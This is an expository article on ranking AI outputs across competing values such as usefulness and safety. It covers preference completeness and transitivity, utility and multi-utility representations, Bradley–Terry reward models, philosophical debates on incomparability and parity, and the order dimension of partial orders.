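# Ranking AI outputs on several independent values: partial orders, interval orders, additive scores and learned reward models

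## Preference relations, their numerical representation, and reward models

An AI system's outputs, which include both what it writes and what it does, can be good in some respects and bad in others. For example, an answer may be useful but unsafe. Ranking outputs on several values means deciding which output in each pair is better overall, then asking whether numbers can represent those decisions. Economists and measurement theorists worked out most of the theory decades before anyone trained a language model. It now has a practical use because developers train AI systems on numerical scores fitted to human comparisons.

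Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" A reviewer scores each of five candidate answers from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for safety.

| Answer | Content | Usefulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A dose and a schedule, with the risks in half a sentence | 8 | 3 |
| A+ | The same as A, with a clearer schedule | 9 | 3 |
| B | How the two drugs interact, and advice to ask a pharmacist; no dose | 4 | 7 |
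| B+ | The same as B, plus the symptoms that call for a doctor | 4 | 8 |
| C | A low dose for a day or two, with a proper warning | 6 | 5 |

One output Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good on every value dimension and better on at least one. Five answers make ten pairs, and Pareto dominance ranks two of them, placing A+ above A and B+ above B. In each of the other eight pairs, one answer is more useful and the other is safer, so neither dominates.

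### Four verdicts on a pair

The basic relation is weak preference, written $x \succeq y$, which means "x is at least as good as y". For any two outputs x and y, we can ask whether $x \succeq y$ and whether $y \succeq x$, and the two yes-or-no answers combine into four possible verdicts.

| Is $x \succeq y$? | Is $y \succeq x$? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | x is better (strict preference, $x \succ y$) |
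| No | Yes | y is better ($y \succ x$) |
| Yes | Yes | x and y are equally good (indifference, $x \sim y$) |
| No | No | x and y are incomparable |

Most economics omits the last row. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe a person's preferences as her answers to a questionnaire with three boxes for each pair: I prefer x, I prefer y, I regard them as equally desirable. They assume that she ticks a box for every pair. This assumption is called completeness, and it means that of any two outputs, one is at least as good as the other. Philosophers dispute whether a pair like A and B is really incomparable, equal, or just hard to judge, but the definitions allow all three.

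People can often choose without having complete preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who knows which of five objects she likes best, so she doesn't need to rank the other four to choose one.

Transitivity is the other standard condition. If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. A relation can be complete or transitive without being both, as two simple rules for combining value dimensions show. Under a unanimity rule, x is at least as good as y when it is at least as good on every dimension. The strict part of this rule is Pareto dominance. The rule is transitive but, as the eight open pairs show, incomplete. Majority rule over three dimensions with no ties is complete but can fail to be transitive. Suppose three new answers rank, from best to worst, p, q, r on usefulness,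 q, r, p on safety and r, p, q on honesty. Then p beats q on two of the three dimensions, q beats r on two, and r beats p on two.

People's own comparisons can also be intransitive. Osborne and Rubinstein report on an online questionnaire that asked each respondent to compare all 36 pairs of nine holiday packages, each described by a city, a hotel rating, a food rating and a price. Of roughly 1,300 sets of responses, only 15% contained no violation of transitivity, and the median respondent violated it in 6 of the 84 possible triples. A quarter of respondents were inconsistent over three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features in a different order. Many of the consistent respondents may have used a shortcut, since their answers fitted a simple rule such as looking only at the price. This is fairly direct evidence that people find it difficult to be consistent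 when comparing options on several dimensions.

The best-known argument that a rational judge's preferences should be transitive is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers the first of three stamps to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. A dealer can sell her three swaps in a row, leaving her with her original stamp and 30 cents less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the argument assumes that stamps and money combine into a single package, and that each swap is always worth some amount of money to her, whatever she has already paid. Someone who denies either assumption can have cyclic preferences without being open to this loss. Still, a cycle makes it hard to use a ranking to guide a choice, because every option in it loses to another.

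### What a representation theorem does

Numbers are easier to work with than long lists of verdicts. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe the project of representational measurement as finding out which observations people can usefully recode in familiar mathematical structures, most often the real numbers. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, divide it into the representation problem, which is to show that suitable numbers exist, and the uniqueness problem, which is to find out how much freedom remains in choosing them.

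A representation theorem solves the first problem by linking conditions on a judge's comparisons to a numerical description of them. In the strongest theorems, the conditions are necessary and sufficient, so a violation proves that no such description exists. In others, the conditions are only sufficient, and some comparisons that violate them can still be described this way.

The simplest case concerns finitely many outputs. A utility function for a ranking is a function u with

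$$x \succeq y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(x) \ge u(y).$$

A ranking of finitely many outputs has a utility function exactly when it is complete and transitive. Any ranking with a utility function has both properties because the relation "at least as large as" between real numbers has them. For the converse, Osborne and Rubinstein build the function by repeatedly removing the worst outputs, including any ties, and giving them the next whole number. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that every round has a worst output to remove. For example, if a cautious reviewer ranks B+ first, then B and C as exact equals, then A+, then A, the function gives A 1, A+ 2, B and C 3 each, and B+ 4.

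The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 are one choice among infinitely many. Any increasing transformation of a utility function represents the same ranking, so −50, 2, 3 and 1,000 would work equally well. Conversely, any two utility functions for this reviewer put the five answers in the same order, so each is an increasing transformation of the other. The utility function is therefore unique only up to an increasing transformation, and its values represent only the order of the answers.

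When there are infinitely many possible outputs, a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function. Suppose usefulness and safety can each take any real value from 0 to 1, and safety decides every comparison, with usefulness only breaking ties. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that this ranking has no utility function, although it is complete and transitive. Each level of safety would need its own interval of utilities, running from the least useful output at that level to the most useful, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would then contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many levels of safety and only countably many rationals. Theorems for infinite sets therefore add a further condition, usually continuity, which roughly means that a small enough change in two outputs never overturns a strict preference between them.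 Continuity is sufficient but not necessary, since some rankings that break it still have utility functions.

### Ordinal and cardinal scores

Scores are ordinal if only their order is meaningful, and cardinal if the differences between them are meaningful too. The cautious reviewer's numbers are ordinal, so we can't use them to compare the step from A+ to B with the step from B to B+. Temperature in Celsius is cardinal, since the difference between 41° and 43° is the same as the difference between 27° and 29°. The zero and unit of a cardinal scale are arbitrary, so $u$ and $au + b$, with $a$ positive, are treated as the same scale. Length also has a natural zero, so one length can be twice another.

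A judge has to supply more than a ranking of the outputs to turn an ordinal scale into a cardinal one. The classical method, due to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, also asks the judge to compare lotteries over the outputs. Suppose A has utility 0 and B+ has utility 1. If the reviewer is indifferent between C for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of B+ and a 40% chance of A, then C has utility 0.6. This works only if her choices among gambles are consistent with expected utility, which is a much stronger requirement than transitivity over five answers.

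The scores for usefulness and safety raise the same issue. Pareto dominance uses only their order within each dimension, so it would rank the same two pairs if the safety scores changed from 3, 5, 7 and 8 to 3, 5, 70 and 800. Adding the scores also uses the size of the differences. A leads B by four points of usefulness and trails it by four points of safety, so their totals are equal. That makes them equally good overall only if four points are worth the same on both scales, which the scores don't establish.

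### How developers train a reward model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to the ibuprofen question. Lambert (2025) describes the usual alternative in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is a learned function that gives an output a number meant to predict which outputs people prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

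Each record in the data consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that these labels are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that a labeller may reward a confident but wrong answer. *RENEW* (2026) describes a version of the method for actions, in which people compare two trajectory segments (short stretches of a system's behaviour) and label the pair 1, 0, or 0.5 for "equally preferred". None of these three labels lets people record that the segments are incomparable.

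Some developers collect whole rankings. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained in this way, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into all the pairs it contained. A ranking of the five ibuprofen answers would yield ten pairs. A labeller using this format cannot decline to compare A with B or report a cycle. The format therefore makes each ranking complete and transitive, whether or not her preferences are.

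To turn labels into numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each output x has a reward r(x), and the probability that a judge prefers x to y is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, σ, of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1 gives about 0.73, a difference of 2 about 0.88 and a difference of 3 about 0.95. Economists have long used the same formula under the name "binary logit", as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

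Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

The loss is about 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and about 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, in which case training pushes harder to reverse the order. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, used a reward model built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters. It reports that a single pass through the human comparisons worked best.

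### What the reward numbers mean

Bradley–Terry rewards are cardinal in the sense that the sizes of the differences between them matter. Doubling every reward changes the predicted preference probabilities, but adding the same constant to every reward does not. When all comparisons are between answers to the same prompt, this constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a reward of 5 on the ibuprofen question and 3 on a tax question does not show that the first answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should test a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons, and should not read its raw score as an absolute utility.

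The utility gap implied by a given preference probability depends on how judges disagree. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that yields the Bradley-Terry formula. Every answer has a fixed true utility, each annotator's judgment adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two answers follows a standard logistic distribution. If that difference instead follows a standard normal distribution, a utility gap of 1 means annotators prefer the better answer with probability 0.84 rather than 0.73.

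Among the five answers, a small improvement that nobody disputes can produce a bigger gap in scores than a large difference that divides people. If 73 of 100 labellers prefer B to A, the best-fitting gap is about 1. If all 100 prefer A+ to A, because it is the same answer with a clearer schedule, a larger gap always fits better, so no finite gap fits best. Labellers could report how strongly they prefer an answer, but according to Lambert, the common practice is to reduce such ratings to chosen and rejected. Meta included preference strength in the loss for its Llama 2 models but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

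How much this matters depends on how the rewards are used. Developers can have a language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward (best-of-N sampling). This procedure uses only the order of the rewards, so Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only be correct up to an increasing transformation. Their argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, where the training algorithm averages rewards over many outputs and weighs them against a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Multiplying every reward by ten reduces the penalty's relative weight to a tenth. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, combines reward modeling and reinforcement learning into one step but still learns from the same pairwise labels.

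A reward model that gives each output a single number is a utility function, whatever its scale. It predicts that most judges will prefer x to y exactly when r(x) is greater than r(y), so its predicted majorities are complete and transitive even when the labels are not. Equal scores for A and B may mean that labellers found them equal, could not compare them, or split into two firm camps. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, describes preferences as multidimensional but "squashed into one number".

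What structure do comparisons across several values have if we don't require a verdict on every pair of outputs? Can a learned reward model have that structure, or does the way developers collect labels and fit rewards rule it out?

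## Incomparable, equally good, or too close to tell

A reviewer compares answer A, which gives a dose with little warning, with answer B, which explains the interaction but gives no dose. She says neither is better. She may mean that they are exactly equally good, or that they are incomparable. Philosophers tell these apart by improving one answer slightly and asking again.

### The small-improvement argument

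Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, call this the most influential argument that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor as good as another. It applies to the ibuprofen answers as follows.

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would be better than B.
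5. So A and B are not equally good.

Step 4 follows from transitivity. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be at least as good as A, and A at least as good as B. If B were also at least as good as A+, then A would be at least as good as A+, which contradicts premise 2. So A+ would be strictly better than B. Transitivity also implies that A+ and B are incomparable, because if B were at least as good as A+, it would be better than A, which contradicts premise 1.

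No single score can reproduce these verdicts. For example, if we add the usefulness and safety scores, A and B each total 11 and A+ totals 12, so the small improvement puts A+ ahead of B.

Premise 2 is the hardest to dispute, since A+ Pareto dominates A. It does require that the improvement count towards whatever the reviewer is comparing. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) warns against versions of the argument that add an arbitrary bonus, such as a dollar, to one of the options, because the bonus may be irrelevant to the original comparison. If a clearer schedule makes users more likely to follow risky advice, A+ should have a lower safety score than A and would no longer Pareto dominate it.

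Premises 1 and 3 are harder to establish because they are negative claims. A reviewer who hesitates between A+ and B hasn't judged that A+ is better, but she hasn't necessarily judged that it is *not* better. Chang cites empirical work suggesting that people do make the judgments the argument needs, but those judgments could be wrong.

### Do we just not know which is better?

The philosopher Donald Regan holds that of any two things, described fully enough, either one is better or they are precisely equal in value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. If he is right, the premises are never all true. If A and B are equal, A+ is better than B, so premise 3 is false. Otherwise, either A or B is better, so premise 1 is false. On this view, we find the premises plausible only because the comparison involves many considerations and we can't tell which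 premise is false.

Chang replies with a case in which there seems to be nothing left to find out. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and the only question is which tastes better to you right now, which you are the authority on. You might judge that neither does, add whipped cream to the pie, agree that the pie has improved, and still judge that neither dessert tastes better. She also argues that we need only be sure enough to act. Someone on the way to work can be sure enough that the kitchen light is off to keep going without checking, and can be equally sure that neither of two options is better.

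Taste is a favourable example for Chang, and she allows for a margin of error even there. In the ibuprofen question, by contrast, the reviewer doesn't know which blood-pressure drug the user takes or whether the user has kidney disease. Either fact could decide between A and B, so ignorance explains at least part of her hesitation.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare, because he would still have to decide how much each counts. The same seems true of the reviewer. Even if she could estimate the harm from A exactly, she could not work out from that estimate how much usefulness is worth the harm. A defender of the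 ignorance account has to say that there is a correct exchange rate between usefulness and harm, and that the reviewer doesn't know it either. This position is coherent, but Wang describes it as a minority one, and it commits its defenders to exact facts about value that nobody has an obvious way to discover.

### Is "better" just vague?

A man with thinning hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, John Broome argues that "better" is vague in the same way. On the theory he uses, a vague word has several permissible precise meanings, called sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them.

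For the ibuprofen answers, each sharpening could be an exchange rate. Suppose one point of safety is worth somewhere between 0.8 and 1.5 points of usefulness, and no rate within that range is more correct than any other. The totals at three of these rates are:

| Usefulness points per safety point | A | A+ | B | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 9.6 | A+, A, B |
| 1.1 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 11.7 | A+, B, A |
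| 1.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 | B, A+, A |

At every rate, A is better than B, worse than B, or equal to B, but it is indefinite which. Premise 1 is true only at a rate of exactly 1, and premise 3 only at rates of 1.25 or more. The two premises are never true together, so the small-improvement argument fails. It seems convincing because each premise is true at some permissible rate, so neither is definitely false.

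Broome also has to show that there are no pairs for which all three verdicts are definitely false. He imagines keeping A fixed while B improves in steps, from definitely worse than A to definitely better. Suppose all three verdicts were definitely false for a stretch in the middle. Because "better" is vague, this stretch would have blurred edges, and at the upper edge A would definitely not be better than B, but it would be unclear whether B was better than A. Broome once argued that this asymmetry is enough to make B definitely better, which would rule out the blurred edge and therefore the middle stretch.

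Broome now accepts a counterexample to his principle from Luke Elson, who prefers holidays in large countries to holidays in other countries, and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination for him than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland, because France may not count as large. Broome considers the example contrived and thinks his principle may hold in ordinary cases, but the principle can no longer support the vagueness account on its own.

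Chang's main objection, in another chapter of the book, is that stipulation can settle vague cases but not hard comparisons. If we decide how much hair a man must lose to count as bald, we settle whether this man is bald. But if a teacher stipulates that one of two very different finger paintings by children is more beautiful, the question of how they compare stays open. Some defenders of the vagueness account attribute this to anxiety about important choices, but Chang points out that very little depends on the finger paintings.

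Something similar would happen with the ibuprofen answers if a developer wrote a guideline that valued one point of safety at 1.2 points of usefulness. Every reviewer who followed it would put B above A, but they could still sensibly ask whether 1.2 was a good rate. This differs from baldness, but the difference isn't decisive, because questions about value may stay open after a stipulation because people care about the answer, even if no further fact settles it. Chang replies that vagueness would then explain little about why the choice is hard. Chang and Broome also disagree about someone who swaps A+ for B and then B for A. Broome thinks one of the swaps must be a mistake, whereas Chang thinks a rational person may make both.

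### Parity

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that A and B are therefore incomparable. She proposes parity as a fourth way for two options to compare. When two options are on a par, neither is better and they are not equally good.

She defines parity by the difference in value between the options. If one option is better, the difference is nonzero and favours that option. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference is nonzero but favours neither, as with the sorbet and the pie, both delicious in very different ways. If they are incomparable, there is no difference in value between them, not even a difference of zero.

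The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Chang's argument that such options are comparable, using Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. The argument uses an imaginary series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each is slightly less creative than the one before, and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is therefore comparable with the last sculptor. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

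This principle is not true of every ranking. Suppose B is safer than A, and we lower A's usefulness one point at a time. At 5, A is still more useful than B, so the two are incomparable under Pareto dominance. At 4, they are equally useful, so B dominates and the one-point change has made the pair comparable. Chang can reply that Pareto dominance is too crude a rule to capture how good the answers are, but then she needs a separate reason to believe that real comparisons never have such boundaries. Elson has also asked whether her argument has the same flaw as the old puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap.

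A ranking built on "at least as good as" cannot distinguish parity from incomparability, because in both cases neither option is at least as good as the other. Both violate completeness. Chang thinks they differ in what a person can rationally do. She regards a choice between incomparable options as arbitrary and outside the scope of reason, but thinks a person facing options on a par can commit to one and so give herself a new reason to choose it. Others explain parity without adding a fourth basic relation. Joshua Gert gives each option a range of values instead of a single one, and Wlodek Rabinowicz says that two options are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either.

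### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

Philosophers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" inconsistently, and some treat them as synonyms. It helps to use "incommensurable" for values and "incomparable" for options. Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both.

Options can be comparable even when the values they involve are incommensurable. In Chang's example, no unit measures how much an apple pie and a lifetime achievement each contribute to a person's well-being, yet the achievement plainly contributes more. Similarly, nobody needs an exchange rate between clarity and safety to see that B is better than a slightly clearer answer that recommends ten times the normal dose.

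Neither answer in that example Pareto dominates the other, so a lack of dominance doesn't show that two outputs are incomparable. Wang makes the same point with a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. A sensible reviewer might be able to rank several of the eight pairs of ibuprofen answers that dominance does not rank.

Two options can also be incomparable, or on a par, when only one value is involved. The sorbet and the pie both give pleasure, but the pleasures differ in kind as well as in amount. Reducing usefulness and safety to a single value called "helpfulness" would therefore not guarantee that every pair of answers could be ranked.

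### Why a reviewer cannot say

When reviewers say they cannot tell which output is better, the dimensions may conflict, the difference may be too small to notice, or the reviewers may lack information. Each case needs a different model.

| Source | Example | What would break the deadlock | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between dimensions | A and B, with all the facts known | A large improvement, or a decision about how much each dimension counts | A ranking that leaves some pairs incomparable |
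| Difference too small to notice | B and a version of B with one sentence reworded | Pointing out the difference, or making it bigger | A scale with a margin of error |
| Missing information | A and B, for a user whose other medicines the reviewer doesn't know | The missing fact | Probabilities over the possible facts |

A developer can tell these cases apart by asking a reviewer about each dimension separately. If usefulness and safety conflict, she will say firmly that A is more useful and B is safer. If the difference is too small to notice, she will have no firm verdict on either dimension. If she lacks information, she may say her answer depends on what else the user takes, and the developer can supply that fact and ask again.

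Small improvements are also informative, but they can make answers seem incomparable when the reviewer has only missed small differences. Suppose overall quality were a single number and the reviewer noticed only gaps of more than 1. If A were worth 10.0, B 10.8 and A+ 11.2, she would notice that A+ was better than A but see no difference between B and either of them. All three premises of the small-improvement argument would seem true to her, even though the answers had a complete ranking.

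Chang recommends enlarging an improvement that falls within the margin of error. That advice doesn't help in this example, because the improvement of 1.2 is already noticeable. If A and B are merely too close to tell apart, B is at most 1 better than A. Improving A by more than 2, twice the smallest difference the judge can notice, would then always make A noticeably better. If the judge still has no verdict after that, the difference between A and B was not simply too small. A conflict between dimensions can prevent a verdict even after an improvement that large.

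How often people choose each answer is much less informative. Labellers might split evenly between A and B for any of these reasons, or because the answers are exactly equal. Wang makes this point about entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. Entropy can be high when the options are equal, when the model is uncertain, or when the options are incomparable, so high entropy alone can't tell an AI system that a choice is hard, as some might propose.

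Several of these sources can operate at once, and a group of people adds another. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) distinguish between features of a situation that a system hasn't learned yet and cases where people have no agreed standard for it to learn. They extend Chang's idea of parity to groups whose members have different interests and different amounts of power. A doctor and a patient might each have a clear preference between A and B but have none as a group.

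### Does every choice reveal a trade-off?

A sceptic can object that the chatbot has to send something, and that sending B instead of A trades four points of usefulness for four points of safety even if we call the two incomparable. Economists following Paul Samuelson and John Hicks infer preferences from choices in this way. If an agent chooses consistently across many cases, a utility function can describe all its choices, and it is unclear what incomparability would add.

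Wang replies that this method assumes completeness from the start. Someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, but she may also have found the two incomparable and picked one arbitrarily, or found the choice hard at first and then formed a preference by thinking it over. Her choice doesn't show which of these happened. Broome adds that choosing rationally doesn't require judging that one option is better. In the story of Buridan's ass, the animal starves because it has no reason to prefer one pile of hay to another, and Broome regards its paralysis as a failure of rationality, not a result of it.

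A series of choices can provide more evidence. Someone who chooses A over B and later chooses B over A+ cannot be following any fixed utility function, because B would have to score no higher than A but at least as high as A+, which scores higher than A. She may be picking freely between incomparable answers, but she may also have made a mistake or changed her mind, so her choices alone don't show that the answers are incomparable.

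Still, the sceptic is right that a system which always acts on a weighted total has an exchange rate between its values. Wang describes self-driving car software that scores each possible path by adding weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and other objectives, then picks the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. According to Wang, nobody claims that those weights are a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk. We can learn the car's trade-off from its behaviour, but not whether that trade-off is right or whether there is a single right one.

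### Chang's proposal for AI design

Chang applied her view to AI in a talk at Oxford in February 2025, which Cheng summarises in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. Chang described two mistakes developers make when designing AI. One is to use non-evaluative proxies for values, as when a hiring system looks for CVs that resemble those of current staff. The other is to assume that when a machine compares two options, one must be better or they must be equal.

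She asks developers to build systems that work directly with facts about value, and to specialise them by the kind of value problem they address. She also wants these systems to recognise hard choices and leave them to people, who can commit to an option or drift into one without committing. On her view, committing to an option makes it more valuable. A machine that only predicted people's commitments could not replace them, since the added value depends on people actually committing.

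*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project led by Chang to develop the idea using simplified "toy" models. In its recruitment example, the system flags a hard choice between candidates, and the hiring committee decides which values matter most. That decision also affects how the algorithm works afterwards. In the ibuprofen question, the system might flag the choice between A and B as hard. If a medical team then committed to safety, the system would prefer B and give safety more weight in later comparisons. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang calls recognising hard cases "a necessary fix for alignment", which is a strong claim to rest on toy models.

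Wang objects that Chang doesn't say which kinds of AI she has in mind, and that asking a person is impractical when a system, such as a self-driving car, must decide quickly. Wang also doubts that large numbers of labellers could use an "incommensurable" option reliably, because they would have to distinguish it from indifference and uncertainty. Developers could avoid part of this problem by asking only for ordinary comparisons of A with B, A+ with A, and A+ with B, and inferring the rest. Labellers would still need to be able to answer "neither", and each pair would take more of their time.

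A system can also flag hard choices without settling whether parity exists. Wang suggests combining several reward models that weight the same objectives differently, and accepting a verdict only when they all agree. If one model uses a rate of 0.8 and another uses 1.5, both rank A+ above A, but they disagree about how A compares with B and how A+ compares with B. Regan could treat the two rates as guesses at a single correct one, Broome could treat them as sharpenings of "better", and Chang could treat the disagreement as a sign of parity. The system would flag the same pairs under all three interpretations.

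## Partial orders and representation by several utility functions

Wang's suggestion of accepting a verdict only when several reward models agree is an instance of a general theory. Every transitive ranking, however many pairs it leaves incomparable, can be described exactly by a set of functions that must all agree before one output ranks above another. A single function captures only part of an incomplete ranking, though that part is enough for some purposes.

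### What one function can do

In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order has a complete extension, a ranking that keeps all its strict preferences and also ranks every pair it left incomparable. To build one, we take an incomparable pair, rank it either way, add the comparisons that transitivity then requires, and repeat. Ranking x above y could create a cycle only if y were already ranked at least as high as x, but then the pair would not be incomparable. For infinitely many outputs, the proof also needs the axiom of choice. *Theory Szpilrajn*, a computer-checked proof for the Isabelle proof assistant, also covers rankings with ties.

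Pareto dominance ranks two of the six pairs among A, A+, B and B+. If we put A above B+, transitivity settles the other three open pairs, and the complete order is A+, A, B+, B. If we put B above A+ instead, we get B+, B, A+, A.

A complete order on a finite set has a utility function, so for any finite partial order, some function respects every strict preference. Here are two such functions, f and g, for the ibuprofen answers.

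| Answer | Usefulness | Safety | f = 2 × usefulness + safety | g = usefulness + 2 × safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 19 | 14 |
| A+ | 9 | 3 | 21 | 15 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 15 | 18 |
| B+ | 4 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 17 | 16 |

Both functions put A+ above A and B+ above B, but they order the other eight pairs differently. Each is a one-way representation, meaning that a better output always gets a higher score and equally good outputs get equal scores, but a higher score doesn't imply a better output. *Partial representations of orderings* (Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon, 2024) uses the standard name for such a function, Richter–Peleg utility.

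Someone who sees only f cannot recover the partial order. A+ beats A by 2 points because it dominates A, but A beats C by the same margin only because f counts usefulness double. According to *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (2024), this loss of information motivated economists to use several functions at once. A one-way function still helps a developer who only needs an answer that no other answer dominates, because the highest-scoring answer is never dominated. For example, maximising f gives A+, and maximising g gives B+.

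### Requiring several functions to agree

A multi-utility representation of a ranking is a set U of utility functions with

$$x \succeq y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(x) \ge u(y) \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

A set of utility functions gives one of four verdicts on any pair of outputs. The first output is better than the second if no function gives it a lower value and at least one gives it a higher value, and worse in the reverse case. The two are equally good if every function gives them the same value, and incomparable if two functions rank them in opposite orders. The set can therefore distinguish a tie from a conflict, which a single score cannot do.

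The usefulness and safety columns together represent Pareto dominance on the five answers, and so do f and g. Both pairs also reproduce the comparisons in the small-improvement argument, since both functions in each pair rank A+ above A, but one ranks B above both A and A+ while the other ranks it below both.

Every partial order has a multi-utility representation. The proof uses one function for each output z, which gives 1 to every output at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x gets a 1 whenever y does. If x is not at least as good as y, the function for z = y gives 1 to y and 0 to x, so not every function scores x at least as high as y. Conversely, any ranking with a multi-utility representation must be transitive, because if every function scores x at least as high as y and y at least as high as w, then every function scores x at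 least as high as w. No set of functions can therefore represent a preference cycle in this way.

The theorem covers the earlier ranking in which safety always decides and usefulness only breaks ties, although that ranking has no utility function. It has a multi-utility representation with one 0-or-1 function for each combination of safety and usefulness, but no finite set of functions can represent it. If one did, a better output would score at least as high on every function and higher on at least one, so the sum of the functions would be a one-way function. Because the ranking is complete, that sum would also be an ordinary utility function, which the ranking does not have.

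Representing a partial order by a finite set of utility functions, or by continuous ones, requires further conditions. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, obtained continuous and semicontinuous representations by a vector of utilities for preferences that are not too incomplete. (A semicontinuous function may jump at a point, but only in one direction.) Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that the requirements are surprisingly weak unless the set of functions has to be finite. One of their conditions for the finite case is near-completeness, which *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities* (2024) defines as having no infinite set of mutually incomparable outputs.

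Bosi and colleagues show that one of Evren and Ok's theorems is incorrect, so anyone relying on the continuous results should check the exact conditions. The theorem that every partial order has some multi-utility representation still holds, because the proof above doesn't use continuity.

### How many functions a partial order needs

The order dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of complete orders whose intersection is that order. This means x is at least as good as y exactly when x ranks at least as high as y in every one of those complete orders. The partial order on the five answers has dimension 2. A single complete order would rank every pair, but dominance ranks only two. The orders given by f and g are enough because they rank exactly those two pairs the same way.

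The order dimension is also the smallest number of functions in a multi-utility representation. Each complete order on a finite set can be represented by a function. Conversely, we can turn each function into a complete order by using the remaining functions to break its ties. For example, B and B+ tie on usefulness, and safety breaks the tie, giving the order A+, A, C, B+, B. A and A+ tie on safety, and usefulness breaks that tie, giving B+, B, C, A+, A.

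Suppose an answer can contain a dose, an interaction warning and advice to see a doctor, and that one answer is at least as good as another if it contains everything the other does. The three answers with exactly one of these items and the three with exactly two form a partial order of dimension 3. Each one-item answer is incomparable with the two-item answer that lacks its item, so at least one of the complete orders representing the partial order must rank it above that answer. No complete order can do this for two of the one-item answers. If an order ranked "dose" above "interaction and doctor", and "interaction" above "dose and doctor", it would contain a cycle, because "interaction and doctor" is better than "interaction" and "dose and doctor" is better than "dose". The three one-item answers therefore require three different orders.

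An algorithm can quickly test whether a partial order has dimension at most 2. With two orders, an incomparable pair must go one way in the first and the other way in the second, so each decision forces others. The algorithm follows these consequences until it has ranked everything or reached a contradiction. With three orders, how one order ranks a pair no longer determines how the other two rank it. A test for dimension at most 3 must distribute the required reversals among the three orders without creating a cycle in any of them, which resembles colouring a network with three colours so that no two neighbours share a colour.

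Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a partial order has dimension at most 3, and that the same holds for every larger number. Three proposed orders are quick to check, but deciding whether three suitable orders exist is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Felsner and Mustață (2015), in *The Complexity of the Partial Order Dimension Problem*, proved that dimension 3 is hard to test even for orders with only two levels, like the six answers above. They showed that the problem is equivalent to deciding whether one can draw triangles that contain one another in a prescribed pattern, then used the triangles to encode a logical satisfiability problem already known to be hard.

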